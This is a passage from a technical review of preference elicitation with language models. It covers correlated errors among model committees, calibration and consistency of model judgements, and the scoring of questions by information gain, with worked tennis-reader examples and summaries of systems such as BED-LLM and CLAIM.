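Even when a committee's models come from different companies, they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. Models from the same company agreed more often on errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Swapping in stronger models may therefore make a committee less varied.

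To find out how many independent opinions a committee contains, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. Rewording the prompt or changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference. On a separate task of picking the better of two responses, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

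All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 22 of the 51, the judges gave different wrong answers, so a program that looked for disagreement would have detected a problem. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong answer, and the program would have missed it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes committee failures revealed by differing wrong answers from those hidden by identical ones.

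Reducing the correlation helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would share 1% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.36 they share 4.2%, and at 0.26 they share 3.3%. Those are roughly the correlations Gorbett and colleagues found within and between model families, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The measured rate of shared error hardly moved, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate member would often be worth more than a more unusual one.

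These studies concern questions with a correct or majority answer, so they do not measure how often models make the same mistake about one person's taste. But models that learned from similar text probably share assumptions about people too. Sampled profiles are especially likely to share assumptions, because a single model usually writes and interprets all of them. If that model assumes that tennis fans enjoy match reports, it will predict from every profile that a reader who follows tennis enjoys them. An elicitor that asks only where its committee disagrees will then never ask about match reports, and if the reader doesn't enjoy them, the mistake will remain until the reader complains. Occasionally asking a random or open-ended question gives the elicitor some chance of finding such mistakes.

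### Ignorance, ambivalence and differences between people

Even when a prediction is well founded, a 50% chance of yes can reflect either the elicitor's uncertainty about whether the reader likes satire or answer noise. Wang and colleagues separate the two by simulating further answers and checking whether they change the prediction. If none does, the remaining uncertainty may be answer noise, or the available questions may be irrelevant, and the calculation cannot distinguish these explanations.

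Data from a population raises a related problem. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a comparison in which people have to choose A or B and nobody records who gave which answer. An even split could mean that half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, that everyone wavers, or that nobody has a preference and each person picks at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can distinguish these cases.

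Even when a clear majority chooses one option, most people may have no preference. If 70% choose A over B, as many as 60% could be indifferent and split evenly between the two, while the other 40% all choose A.

Two changes to the data collection resolve the ambiguity. One is to let people say they have no preference, which measures indifference directly. The other is to ask some people the same question twice. Suppose two answers from different people disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 10% of the time. The 40-point gap comes from lasting differences between people, which therefore account for 80% (40/50) of the variation in answers. The other 20% is noise or indifference.

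An elicitor can use this calculation to identify questions worth asking a new person. It can learn lasting differences between people, but it will learn little from a comparison that the same person answers differently each time, however evenly the population splits. CAPE accepts "no preference" as an answer, but OPEN requires a choice between two options, so its program treats an indifferent reader's pick as weak evidence of a preference.

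Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data. The proof assumes that the second answer to a repeated question does not depend on the first. A real person who remembers their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which would make a wavering preference look firm. Waiting longer before asking again reduces that risk but gives the preference more time to change.

### How far to trust the model's estimates

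Most of these methods rely on numbers from a language model, such as the chance that a person with a certain profile would say yes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such numbers are consistent with one another. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, written descriptions of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In some prompts, they asked for the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

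The two kinds of answer should match. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $250, and up to $400 for one that costs $380. The cheaper flight would leave them $50 better off and the more expensive one $20, so the more expensive flight would have to drop by $30 to be equally attractive. If the model's output for the direct question is that the more expensive flight could rise by $10 before the two were equally attractive, its two answers imply that the person prefers different flights.

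No model passed. Ford and colleagues looked for the item values that best fitted each model's answers, without assuming which features mattered. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. When a model compared two offers directly, the result differed significantly from the comparison implied by its separate values in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of cases, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. An elicitor that fits one set of weights to such judgements could therefore recommend a different hotel just because its designer had worded the prompts differently.

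The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show which of the two answers is closer to what the person wants, or whether people would be any more consistent. Its findings are still a good reason to have the person make the comparisons, as OPEN does, and to use the model's judgements mainly to choose and word them.

A model's confidence numbers can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be right. A program can get a model's confidence by asking it to state a number, by reading the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word, or by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers.

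Stated numbers may not follow a consistent scale, as Li and colleagues suspected of GPT-4's probabilities in the GATE study. Ford and colleagues also collected stated numbers, but these were dollar prices rather than levels of confidence.

Repeated runs measure how consistent a model is, not how accurate it is. Ford and colleagues ran every prompt 15 times. Averaging the results removed the random variation between runs, but the conflict between the two kinds of question remained.

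A language model's output probabilities can be badly skewed. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and found a strong bias towards answering yes. In just over half of the model pairs they examined, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%. Asking about both a claim and its opposite catches some of these errors, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An elicitor could likewise ask a model whether the person would prefer A to B, and then whether they would prefer B to A. This check misses cases where the model confidently answers both questions wrongly.

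Training on real answers can correct such biases. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama on earlier people's responses, its confidence closely matched its accuracy on all three datasets, and both rose as it received more answers. When they used Llama without this training to choose Twenty Questions queries by expected information gain, accuracy on the rarest answers was almost 15% lower than with random questions. Choosing questions using a model's unreliable probabilities can therefore be worse than choosing them at random.

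## Scoring questions by disagreement and expected information gain

An elicitor that assigns probabilities to hypotheses about a person's preferences, and can estimate how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, can score every candidate question and ask the highest-scoring one. The usual scores are vote entropy, predictive entropy and expected information gain. They often rank the same question highest, but they treat answer noise differently, which matters a good deal for questions about taste.

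### Three scores for the tennis reader

Suppose the elicitor has four equally likely hypotheses about the tennis reader (two bits of uncertainty) and is considering three questions. The table gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. Replies to the open question fall into four groups: technique, results, equipment and people.

| Hypothesis | "Do you play tennis?" | "Do you prefer tea to coffee?" | "What do you like about tennis articles?" |
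|---|---|---|---|
| Plays, and wants coaching tips | Yes: 0.9 | Yes: 0.5 | Technique: 0.7; others: 0.1 each |
| Follows the tour for the results | Yes: 0.1 | Yes: 0.5 | Results: 0.7; others: 0.1 each |
| Plays, and wants racket reviews | Yes: 0.9 | Yes: 0.5 | Equipment: 0.7; others: 0.1 each |
| Likes profiles of champions | Yes: 0.1 | Yes: 0.5 | People: 0.7; others: 0.1 each |

Vote entropy uses only the likeliest answer under each hypothesis. The program counts one vote per hypothesis for that answer, then calculates the entropy of the votes. In the University of Maryland's *Active Learning* (2014) lecture slides, the formula is

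vote entropy = −Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C)

where V(y) is the number of votes for answer y, C is the size of the committee, and the sum runs over the possible answers. "Do you play tennis?" gets two votes for yes and two for no, so it scores one bit. But a vote carries no record of confidence. If the four probabilities of yes were 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.49, the votes would still split evenly and the question would still score one bit, even though the answer would reveal almost nothing.

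Predictive entropy keeps the probabilities. The program averages them across the hypotheses, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and takes the entropy of the result. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives answer y the probability pᵢ(y), the pooled prediction is

p̄(y) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y)

and the score is its entropy, H(p̄). For "Do you play tennis?" the pooled chance of yes is 0.5, which again gives one bit. Unfortunately, the tea question also has a pooled chance of 0.5 and also scores one bit. The elicitor can't predict the answer to either question, but only one of the answers has anything to do with tennis.

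Expected information gain corrects this by subtracting the answer noise, H(pᵢ), averaged over the hypotheses:

gain = H(p̄) − Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ)

| Question | Predictive entropy | Average answer noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you play tennis?" | 1.00 bits | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| "Do you prefer tea to coffee?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "What do you like about tennis articles?" | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

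The open question has the noisiest answers but still has the highest expected information gain, because four possible groups of answers can separate four hypotheses and a yes or no cannot. The yes/no question would score higher, though, if the chance of a reply in the expected group dropped from 0.7 to below about 0.66, with the rest shared equally among the other groups. The calculation also holds only if a program can sort free-text replies into groups.

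### What an answer does to the belief

Suppose the elicitor asks the open question and the reader replies that they want to fix their second serve. This reply belongs to the technique group, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the coaching hypothesis from 0.25 to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1 each. The entropy of the belief falls from 2 bits to 1.36, a drop of 0.64 bits, which is what the score predicted. (The match is exact only because this example is symmetrical, so every answer is equally informative.)

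The program then has to rescore the remaining questions. The expected information gain of "Do you play tennis?" falls from 0.53 bits to 0.36, because a yes is already likely under the leading hypothesis.

The expected gain of 0.36 bits is an average over two outcomes. A yes would reduce the entropy from 1.36 bits to 0.74. A no would raise it to 1.75, because it would cast doubt on the leading hypothesis without clearly favoring another. A question's expected gain is never negative, but a surprising answer can leave the elicitor less certain than before. This is usually good, since the earlier confidence was probably misplaced.

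### Why information gain measures disagreement

Lindley defined the gain as the drop in the entropy of the belief. To calculate it that way, a program has to update the belief for every possible answer to every candidate question and measure the entropy of each updated belief. This is slow when the hypotheses are complicated, and entropy is hard to estimate over a large space of them.

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues avoided the problem by using a symmetry. On average, learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis exactly as much as learning the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The program can therefore use only its current belief to calculate the gain from the entropies of answers, as in the formula above. For a yes/no question, each entropy depends on a single probability,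 however complicated the hypotheses are.

They named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. The connection with disagreement takes a few lines of algebra, which *Active learning with RESSPECT* (2020), on choosing which short-lived astronomical events to observe, sets out in full. Written out, the gain is

−Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) + Σ wᵢ Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ pᵢ(y)

Replacing the first p̄(y) with its definition, Σ wᵢ pᵢ(y), lets the two terms combine into

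gain = Σ wᵢ Σ pᵢ(y) log₂ (pᵢ(y) / p̄(y))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one member's prediction from the pooled prediction. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The expected information gain is therefore the average distance between the committee's members and their pooled view. For "Do you play tennis?", each member's divergence is

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

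which matches the table. For the tea question, every member's prediction equals the pooled one, so every divergence is zero.

*Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) states the same equivalence under the name Jensen–Shannon divergence. The formula also works for questions with more than two possible answers. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies it to experts' three-way answers about pairs of variables in a causal diagram, and *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves it for answers on a continuous scale.

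Query by committee therefore approximates information gain, using votes in place of probabilities. Houlsby and colleagues tested how much the approximation loses by comparing BALD with vote-based committees, predictive entropy, random selection and several other methods. They used three artificial datasets, eight real classification datasets, and three datasets they had converted into comparisons between pairs of items.

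Votes and predictive entropy both did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points where the two classes met, because neither method can detect noise. Predictive entropy did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, and Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Across the classification datasets, BALD needed fewer labels on average than every other method to reach the same accuracy. It occasionally did poorly on its first few choices, when its model had too little data, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest making those choices at random.

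Predictive entropy is therefore a reasonable score when the answers are nearly free of noise. Answers about taste are unlikely to meet that condition.

### Systems that ignore answer noise

The first systems to combine this kind of scoring with language models mostly assumed that a hypothesis determines the answer. The average answer noise is then zero for every question, and the gain reduces to predictive entropy. For yes/no questions and equally likely hypotheses, the best question is the one that splits the hypotheses most evenly.

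Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied this rule to shopping. Each of their 150 tasks had ten products of the same type, such as phone cases, one of which was the user's target. GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged whether each possible answer was consistent with each product's description. The program then asked the question expected to leave the least entropy about the target. After three questions, it found the target more often than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing, whether or not GPT-4 was prompted to reason first.

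Ten equally likely products represent only 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so little uncertainty remained by the fourth question under any method. GPT-4 also simulated the users based on the target product, which makes their answers unusually easy for GPT-4 to predict.

Unlike a shop's products, the things a person might want cannot all be listed, so Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*) had the model generate its own hypotheses. They tested this on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions in which the questioner has to identify an animal. Before each question, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and proposed five questions. The program then chose the question that split the list most evenly. This worked better than having the model write a single question or pick the best of five itself.

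The chosen questions also eliminated more animals from a separate list of 500, so 20 examples were enough to estimate which questions would work well. Weighting the 20 by the model's probabilities gave significantly worse results than treating them as equally likely, because the model assigned some animals higher probabilities for reasons unrelated to the game.

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added planning to the same basic score. The system simulates the conversation up to three questions ahead and chooses the question whose possible continuations gain the most information. In tests on Twenty Questions, simplified medical diagnosis and computer troubleshooting, it raised success rates by an average of 38.1%, in relative terms, over a model that chose its own questions.

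Their results also show that supplying the right hypotheses can help far more than improving the questions. In one diagnosis test, the true condition was always one of five diseases. Without a list of them, GPT-4 succeeded in 44% of cases when it chose its own questions and 49% with the full system. With the list, these figures rose to 91% and 97%.

Assuming noise-free answers makes sense for some tasks, such as programming, where running a program shows exactly what it outputs. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tested their method on programming, with candidate programs as the hypotheses and test inputs as the questions. Asking for the correct output was more informative than asking whether a given output was correct, similar to the advantage of the open question about tennis. Asking for the output needed no approximation, because a program can compare outputs directly.

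Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that users may answer wrongly or say they don't know, but they leave out this possibility for simplicity. Hu and colleagues note that a patient without a fever could still have COVID-19, so a "no" to a question about fever should make the disease less likely without ruling it out.

An elicitor that ignores noise can ask useless questions. If a model must predict a definite yes or no to the tea question under each of the four hypotheses, it may well predict yes for two and no for the other two, which gives the question the highest possible score. The elicitor can also eliminate the true hypothesis. If each answer has a 10% chance of contradicting that hypothesis, five answers will eliminate it 41% of the time.

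### BED-LLM step by step

*BED-LLM* describes a system of the same name, short for Bayesian experimental design with large language models. It keeps the noise term. Each turn has five steps:

1. A language model lists hypotheses that fit the conversation so far, under instructions to make them varied. The program aims for at least 15 in Twenty Questions and five in the film test.
2. The program checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If the model gives an answer the person actually gave a probability below 0.2 under that hypothesis, the program rejects it. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer. The program removes duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely.
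3. The model proposes candidate questions, 15 in Twenty Questions and eight in the film test, all with fixed options.
4. For each question and hypothesis, the program reads the model's probability for every option, then calculates the expected information gain.
5. The program asks the highest-scoring question and adds the answer to the conversation.

In Twenty Questions, the model gets the hypotheses in step 3 and writes questions meant to divide them evenly. In the film test, it doesn't get the hypotheses, because a question that separates five invented profiles well may be a poor one for the actual user.

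Keeping the noise term adds almost no computation, because it reuses the answer probabilities that the program already needs for each hypothesis to calculate predictive entropy. The program also doesn't need many hypotheses to find the best question. In one Twenty Questions game, five candidate questions ranked in the same order with ten hypotheses as with 85, even though their scores were still changing.

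The rejection step is needed because language models do not reliably account for what the person has said. In one game, after learning that the target was a man associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini listed 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

But this step discards hypotheses that Bayes' rule would only make less likely. Suppose the tennis reader says they play. Two of the four hypotheses gave that answer a probability of 0.1, so the program would discard both and be left with two equally likely hypotheses, or one bit of uncertainty. Bayes' rule would leave 1.47 bits, because the reader may have misread the question or played only once. New hypotheses have to pass the same check, so one careless answer can exclude the true hypothesis for the rest of the conversation. BED-LLM allows for noise when it chooses a question but largely ignores it when it interprets the answer.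 This probably does little harm in a guessing game, but it could matter more with real people.

### Which parts of the system mattered

The Twenty Questions test used 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. The questioner knew the category but not the list of targets, and a second copy of the same model answered its questions. *BED-LLM* reports an average improvement of 37.4 percentage points over a model that simply wrote its own questions.

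The published results cover six models on each of the three sets and include several ablations (versions of the system with one part changed). The table averages each method's success rate over the 18 combinations of model and set. On these averages, the lead over prompting is slightly larger, at 40.4 points.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 70.7% |
| Predictive entropy instead of information gain | 57.6% |
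| Most even split, with each hypothesis fixing the answer | 55.4% |
| Uncertainty measured over hypotheses instead of answers | 42.2% |
| Model reasons, then writes one question | 39.5% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions itself | 38.6% |
| Model writes one question | 30.3% |
| No rejection of contradictory hypotheses | 26.8% |

The rejection step made the biggest difference. Without it, the system did worse than a model with no scoring, because it chose questions to separate hypotheses that the answers had already ruled out. Hu and colleagues likewise found, when they supplied a list of diseases, that a good score cannot make up for bad hypotheses.

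Dropping the noise term lowered performance by 13 points. This is a surprisingly large loss for a game about facts, but many questions about facts have vague answers. Whether an animal is large, or a celebrity controversial, depends on who is answering, and predictive entropy gives such questions high scores. The version that used the model's answer probabilities but left out the noise term did only slightly better than the one that forced a definite answer for each hypothesis. So most of the benefit came from subtracting the noise rather than from having more detailed predictions.

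When the model picked the question itself, it did 32 points worse than the complete system, which chose from the same candidates. So these models could write good questions but could not identify the most informative ones.

Lindley originally defined the gain using uncertainty over hypotheses, so the poor result from measuring it that way needs explaining. His version equals the one based on answers only if all the probabilities come from a single joint distribution, and a language model's probabilities don't. Choosing a celebrity and then predicting an answer about them gives different probabilities from choosing an answer and then predicting the celebrity. *BED-LLM* recommends relying on the model for whichever distribution is simpler. The model's probabilities for yes and no are fairly meaningful, but when it names celebrities, it puts most of the probability on a few very famous ones.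 In a sample of 200 names drawn after two questions, a handful dominated, including Vincent van Gogh. If the answers are free text and the hypotheses come from a short list, the same advice favors relying on the model's probabilities for the hypotheses.

The program also did better when it predicted each answer from the hypothesis alone. Adding the earlier conversation to the prompt lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by only a few points. The conversation is just a distraction if a profile already contains everything relevant.

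The models in these experiments are now old, so it is uncertain how much scoring would help current ones. Kobalczyk and colleagues found a smaller benefit for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, which suggests that the advantage may shrink as models improve. However, *BED-LLM* reported a slightly larger average gain over prompting for the stronger GPT-4o (about 40 points) than for GPT-4o-mini (about 36). Models that reason at length before replying might do some of this scoring themselves, but adding a short reasoning step to the prompt closed less than a quarter of the gap.

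The advantage also shrank when one of the models had 50 questions instead of 20. The other methods caught up on the easier targets, although the complete system stayed ahead throughout. So part of the benefit of scoring is that it needs fewer questions, which still matters when a person has to answer them.

### From guessing games to film preferences

The film test is closer to preference elicitation than Twenty Questions, in which there is a single right answer and most questions have clear replies. It used ratings by 200 real people on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. OpenAI's o3 model turned each person's ratings into a paragraph about their taste, and another language model used the paragraph to play that person. The elicitor could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After each answer, the elicitor recommended ten films, which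 the simulated user rated from 1 to 5.

Information gain led to better-rated recommendations than prompting, but predictive entropy did not, even though it had come second in Twenty Questions. This fits the tennis example. Film fans would give different answers to many questions that reveal nothing about which films they like, and predictive entropy can't rule these questions out. *BED-LLM* gives the example of asking for someone's favourite ice cream.

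Prompting did better relative to information gain when recommending films than in Twenty Questions, where a guess is either right or wrong. A model can recommend reasonable films after a few ordinary questions. Information gain had the clearest advantage when the simulated user and the elicitor were models from different families. This is encouraging because a real person's answers will also differ from what the elicitor predicts.

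The test has some weaknesses as evidence about people. The simulated user answers questions from a tidy paragraph and also provides the ratings, so it is probably more consistent than the person behind the original ratings. With five hypotheses, the program can't measure a gain of more than 2.3 bits from a question, however much the answer reveals. The experiment also didn't test choosing at random from the same candidate questions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement over prompting came from the scoring and how much from generating several questions to choose from. The comparison with predictive entropy isolates the effect of the scoring better, because only the score changed.

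### Choosing one question at a time

A program can use any of these scores greedily, picking the question that scores highest now without considering what it will ask next. Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Houlsby and colleagues point to earlier proofs that greedy choices can come close to the best set.

Greedy selection fails when a question is only useful in preparation for another. Suppose the elicitor wants to know whether a reader prefers well-researched articles or solemn ones. It thinks the two are equally likely, and that the reader is equally likely to mean either one by "serious". Asking what the reader means by "serious" reveals nothing about the preference, and neither does asking whether they like serious articles, because a yes could mean either kind. Each question alone has an expected gain of zero, so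 a greedy program would ask neither. But the two answers together would reveal the preference, which is a gain of one bit.

A language model can sometimes avoid this by combining the two steps and asking directly about well-researched articles. But that question must already be among its candidates, because the score only ranks existing candidates.

Hu and colleagues' simulated conversations are the more general remedy, but the number of conversations grows quickly with each step. With five candidate questions at each step and two possible answers to each, looking three questions ahead means examining 1,000 conversations. They stopped at three steps to save money and found that looking only one step ahead also worked well. Their method averages over the simulated follow-up questions, although the elicitor would choose the best one, so it tends to undervalue a question that has one excellent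 follow-up and several poor ones. Training a model on whole conversations could teach it to plan without this search.

When the elicitor asks several questions at once, their gains do not simply add up. Suppose it sends the tennis reader a short form with two differently worded questions about whether they play. Each gains 0.53 bits on its own, but if the errors in the two answers are independent, the second adds only 0.21 bits to the first. A program that picked the two highest scores could easily choose both. It should instead score the form as a whole, which requires a larger committee. Four equally likely hypotheses contain only two bits of uncertainty, so no form can score higher than that, however many questions it has. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* makes the general point that any practical number of committee members is usually far too small to reflect the combined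 value of many independent questions.

Even a perfectly planned series can include questions that only distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) analyses this problem. If a site publishes no racket reviews, for example, a reader who wants them and a reader who wants coaching tips may choose the same articles. A question that tells these readers apart would still score well, unless the program measured how much the answer would change its predictions of their choices. Houlsby and colleagues partly solve this with a version of the formula that averages over details the designer has marked as irrelevant and counts only the information about the rest.

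## Asking open questions and learning from free-text answers

"What do you like about tennis articles?" had a higher expected information gain than "Do you play tennis?", but only because the example supplied four groups of replies and a probability for each. A real program has to work out both itself before the reader types anything.

### Why open questions are hard to score

Nobody can list every answer to an open question, but a program can sample replies by having a language model play the reader under each hypothesis. However, the same reply can be worded in many ways. Suppose the program samples ten replies under each of four hypotheses and all 40 are worded differently. If it counts each wording as a separate answer, the predictive entropy is log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits and the answer noise is log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so the calculated gain is two bits, the maximum possible for four hypotheses.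 The program would calculate the same gain for an irrelevant open question if all 40 replies were worded differently.

The program could use the language model's probabilities instead of counting. *CLARINET* (2024), which asks questions to narrow down a search, estimates the probability of a simulated answer by adding the model's scores for each token (a word or part of a word). The result depends partly on phrasing, because a model usually gives a short, conventional sentence a higher probability than a long or unusual one with the same meaning. This is one reason *BED-LLM* uses only multiple-choice questions. Entropy gets much harder to estimate as answers become more complex, and a language model's entropy over complex text is usually a poor measure of uncertainty anyway.

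Sampling also misses replies that none of the hypotheses predict. Suppose the reader says they choose articles to read aloud to their daughter, who has just started playing. None of the four hypotheses involves a child, so no simulated reader is likely to say this, and the reply adds almost nothing to the question's score. Yet it may be more useful than any of the expected replies. The score measures only how well a question separates the hypotheses the program already has, so it undervalues open questions most when all those hypotheses are wrong.

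### Grouping simulated replies by meaning

Semantic entropy accounts for answers that say the same thing in different words. A program samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) formalizes this by putting two strings in the same class if they express the same answer to the question. The classes form a finite list, which the formula for information gain requires.

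That measure describes a model's uncertainty about its own answer. An elicitor could adapt it to score open questions:

1. A language model writes several replies to the question under each hypothesis.
2. A model sorts all the replies into groups by meaning, without seeing which hypothesis each came from.
3. The program adds a group for replies that fit nowhere else.
4. For each hypothesis, the program uses the share of replies in each group as that group's probability, and calculates the expected information gain.
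5. If the program asks the question, a model assigns the person's reply to a group and the program updates the belief. If the reply belongs in the extra group, the model writes new hypotheses that could explain it.

The result depends on how finely the model groups the replies. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) prompts a model to group answers only if they would count as the same answer, and to separate any that differ in date, number or specificity. That suits factual questions, but it would separate "my serve" from "my second serve", a difference that may not affect which articles a reader wants. Groups can also be too coarse. If the model merges technique and equipment into one group about playing, the open question's gain falls from 0.64 bits to 0.46, and the program would instead ask "Do you play tennis?", which has a gain of 0.53 bits.

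Small samples exaggerate the information gained from open questions more than from yes/no questions. If the program samples ten replies per hypothesis, chance differences between the samples make a useless question with four equally common groups of answers appear to gain about 0.16 bits on average. A useless yes/no question would appear to gain about 0.05 bits if the program sampled its answers too, but the program can usually avoid this error by reading the model's probabilities for yes and no directly.

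The group for unexpected replies needs care, because giving it the same probability under every hypothesis makes open questions look worse. Suppose that probability is 10%. An unexpected reply would then not favour any of the four hypotheses, so the program counts it as worthless and the gain drops by a tenth, to 0.58 bits.

A better approach is to add a fifth hypothesis, that the reader wants something else. Suppose it has a probability of 0.1 and gives an unexpected reply a 70% chance, while the other four give it none. The gain from the open question then rises to 0.86 bits, and the gain from "Do you play tennis?" falls to 0.48 bits if yes and no are equally likely under the fifth hypothesis. This gives the program a reason to ask the open question while the other four hypotheses might all be wrong. The probability of 0.1 is a guess, though, and the designer would have to tune it on real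 conversations.

Simulated replies may also be too informative. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers from people and language models to an open survey question about how drone operators should handle their data. The typical model-written answer covered four themes in 31 words, while the typical human answer covered one theme in 12 words. The models' answers were also more alike in meaning, and fewer of them included a request to delete the data (11% against 30%). An elicitor that relies on such simulations will overestimate how much it will learn from each open question.

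Because people answer briefly, a theme missing from a reply is only weak evidence that the person isn't interested in it. A reader who mentions only their serve may also like racket reviews. When replies can cover several themes, the program could record separately whether each one was mentioned and give little weight to a theme's absence.

### Which steps researchers have tested

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) is the closest test of grouping and selection. Its program starts with a vague request, such as one for gift ideas, and has five different models answer it. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy. DeepSeek-V3 then writes three candidate questions and a simulated user reply to each. The five models answer the request again with each reply added, and the program picks the question whose reply reduces the entropy most.

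Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the chosen questions. To test the selection step, they also trained a version on questions chosen without it. That version was 12 to 21 percentage points less likely to ask about the right missing detail on three sets of requests. On one set, accuracy fell from 55% to 43%. Selection by grouped answers therefore seems to help, even with only three candidates.

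But the program groups possible responses to the request, not possible replies from the user. It also simulates only one reply to each question, so it measures the gain from that reply rather than the average gain over all the replies a user might give. The program could choose a question because DeepSeek-V3 happened to write an unusually helpful reply to it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Predict answers under each hypothesis | *BED-LLM* tested this with fixed options; *CLARINET* uses free text |
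| Group free text by meaning | Yang and colleagues tested this on responses to a request |
| Choose the question that reduces entropy most | Yang and colleagues tested this with one simulated reply per question |
| Average the gain over groups of a person's possible replies | Proposal |
| Include a hypothesis and a group for the unexpected | Proposal |

Grouping answers could also help with planning. *CA-BED* (2026) looks ahead using a tree with a branch and an updated belief for each possible answer to a question. An open question has too many possible answers for such a tree, but five or six groups would be manageable.

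### Measuring what a reply revealed

A program can also measure how informative a reply was after receiving it. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) did this in *GuessingGame*, where one model tries to identify an everyday object by questioning another. The program's belief about the object is a set of weighted concepts, which starts empty. After each reply, a third model lists relevant concepts and scores each from −1 to 1. The reply "It's shiny and metallic", for instance, produces metal (0.9), steel (0.7) and aluminium (0.6). The program adds any new concepts to the belief and multiplies the weight of any already there by e raised to its new score. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and measures the information gain as the size of the change in the belief.

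In this system, a reply can introduce a concept nobody listed in advance, but its information gain then depends on an arbitrary setting. The new concept had zero probability before the reply, which would make the gain infinite, so the program uses one in a trillion as the earlier probability. If the concept ends up with 10% of the probability, it contributes about 3.7 bits. With a setting of one in a million, it would contribute about 1.7 bits. The measure is still useful for comparing replies under the same setting, and games with higher average gains were shorter.

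The game also gives some evidence that open questions work well. Llama 3.3 70B identified 32% of the objects when it could ask only yes/no questions and 39% when it could ask anything, though only 6% of its questions were then open. When Hutson and colleagues required open questions for everything except the final guess, its success rate rose to 97% and the average successful game took eight questions instead of 23. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 64% to 98.5%.

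Part of that improvement probably came from preventing repetition. Llama tended to ask strings of similar questions, such as whether the object came from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Simply forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate to 80%. An object also has a definite material and shape that the other model can report, whereas a person may not know what they like about tennis articles. The results support including open questions among an elicitor's candidates, but probably overstate how much such questions would help it learn about taste.

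### Turning statements into evidence

Interpreting a reply is easier than scoring a question, because the program has only one reply to consider. Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the reply's probabilities under different hypotheses, so an odd phrasing that is equally unlikely under all of them has no effect. But small differences in style can add up. If each of 30 words is 10% more likely under one hypothesis than another, the whole reply is about 17 times more likely, even if its content favours neither. Systems therefore tend to extract a simpler judgement from the text.

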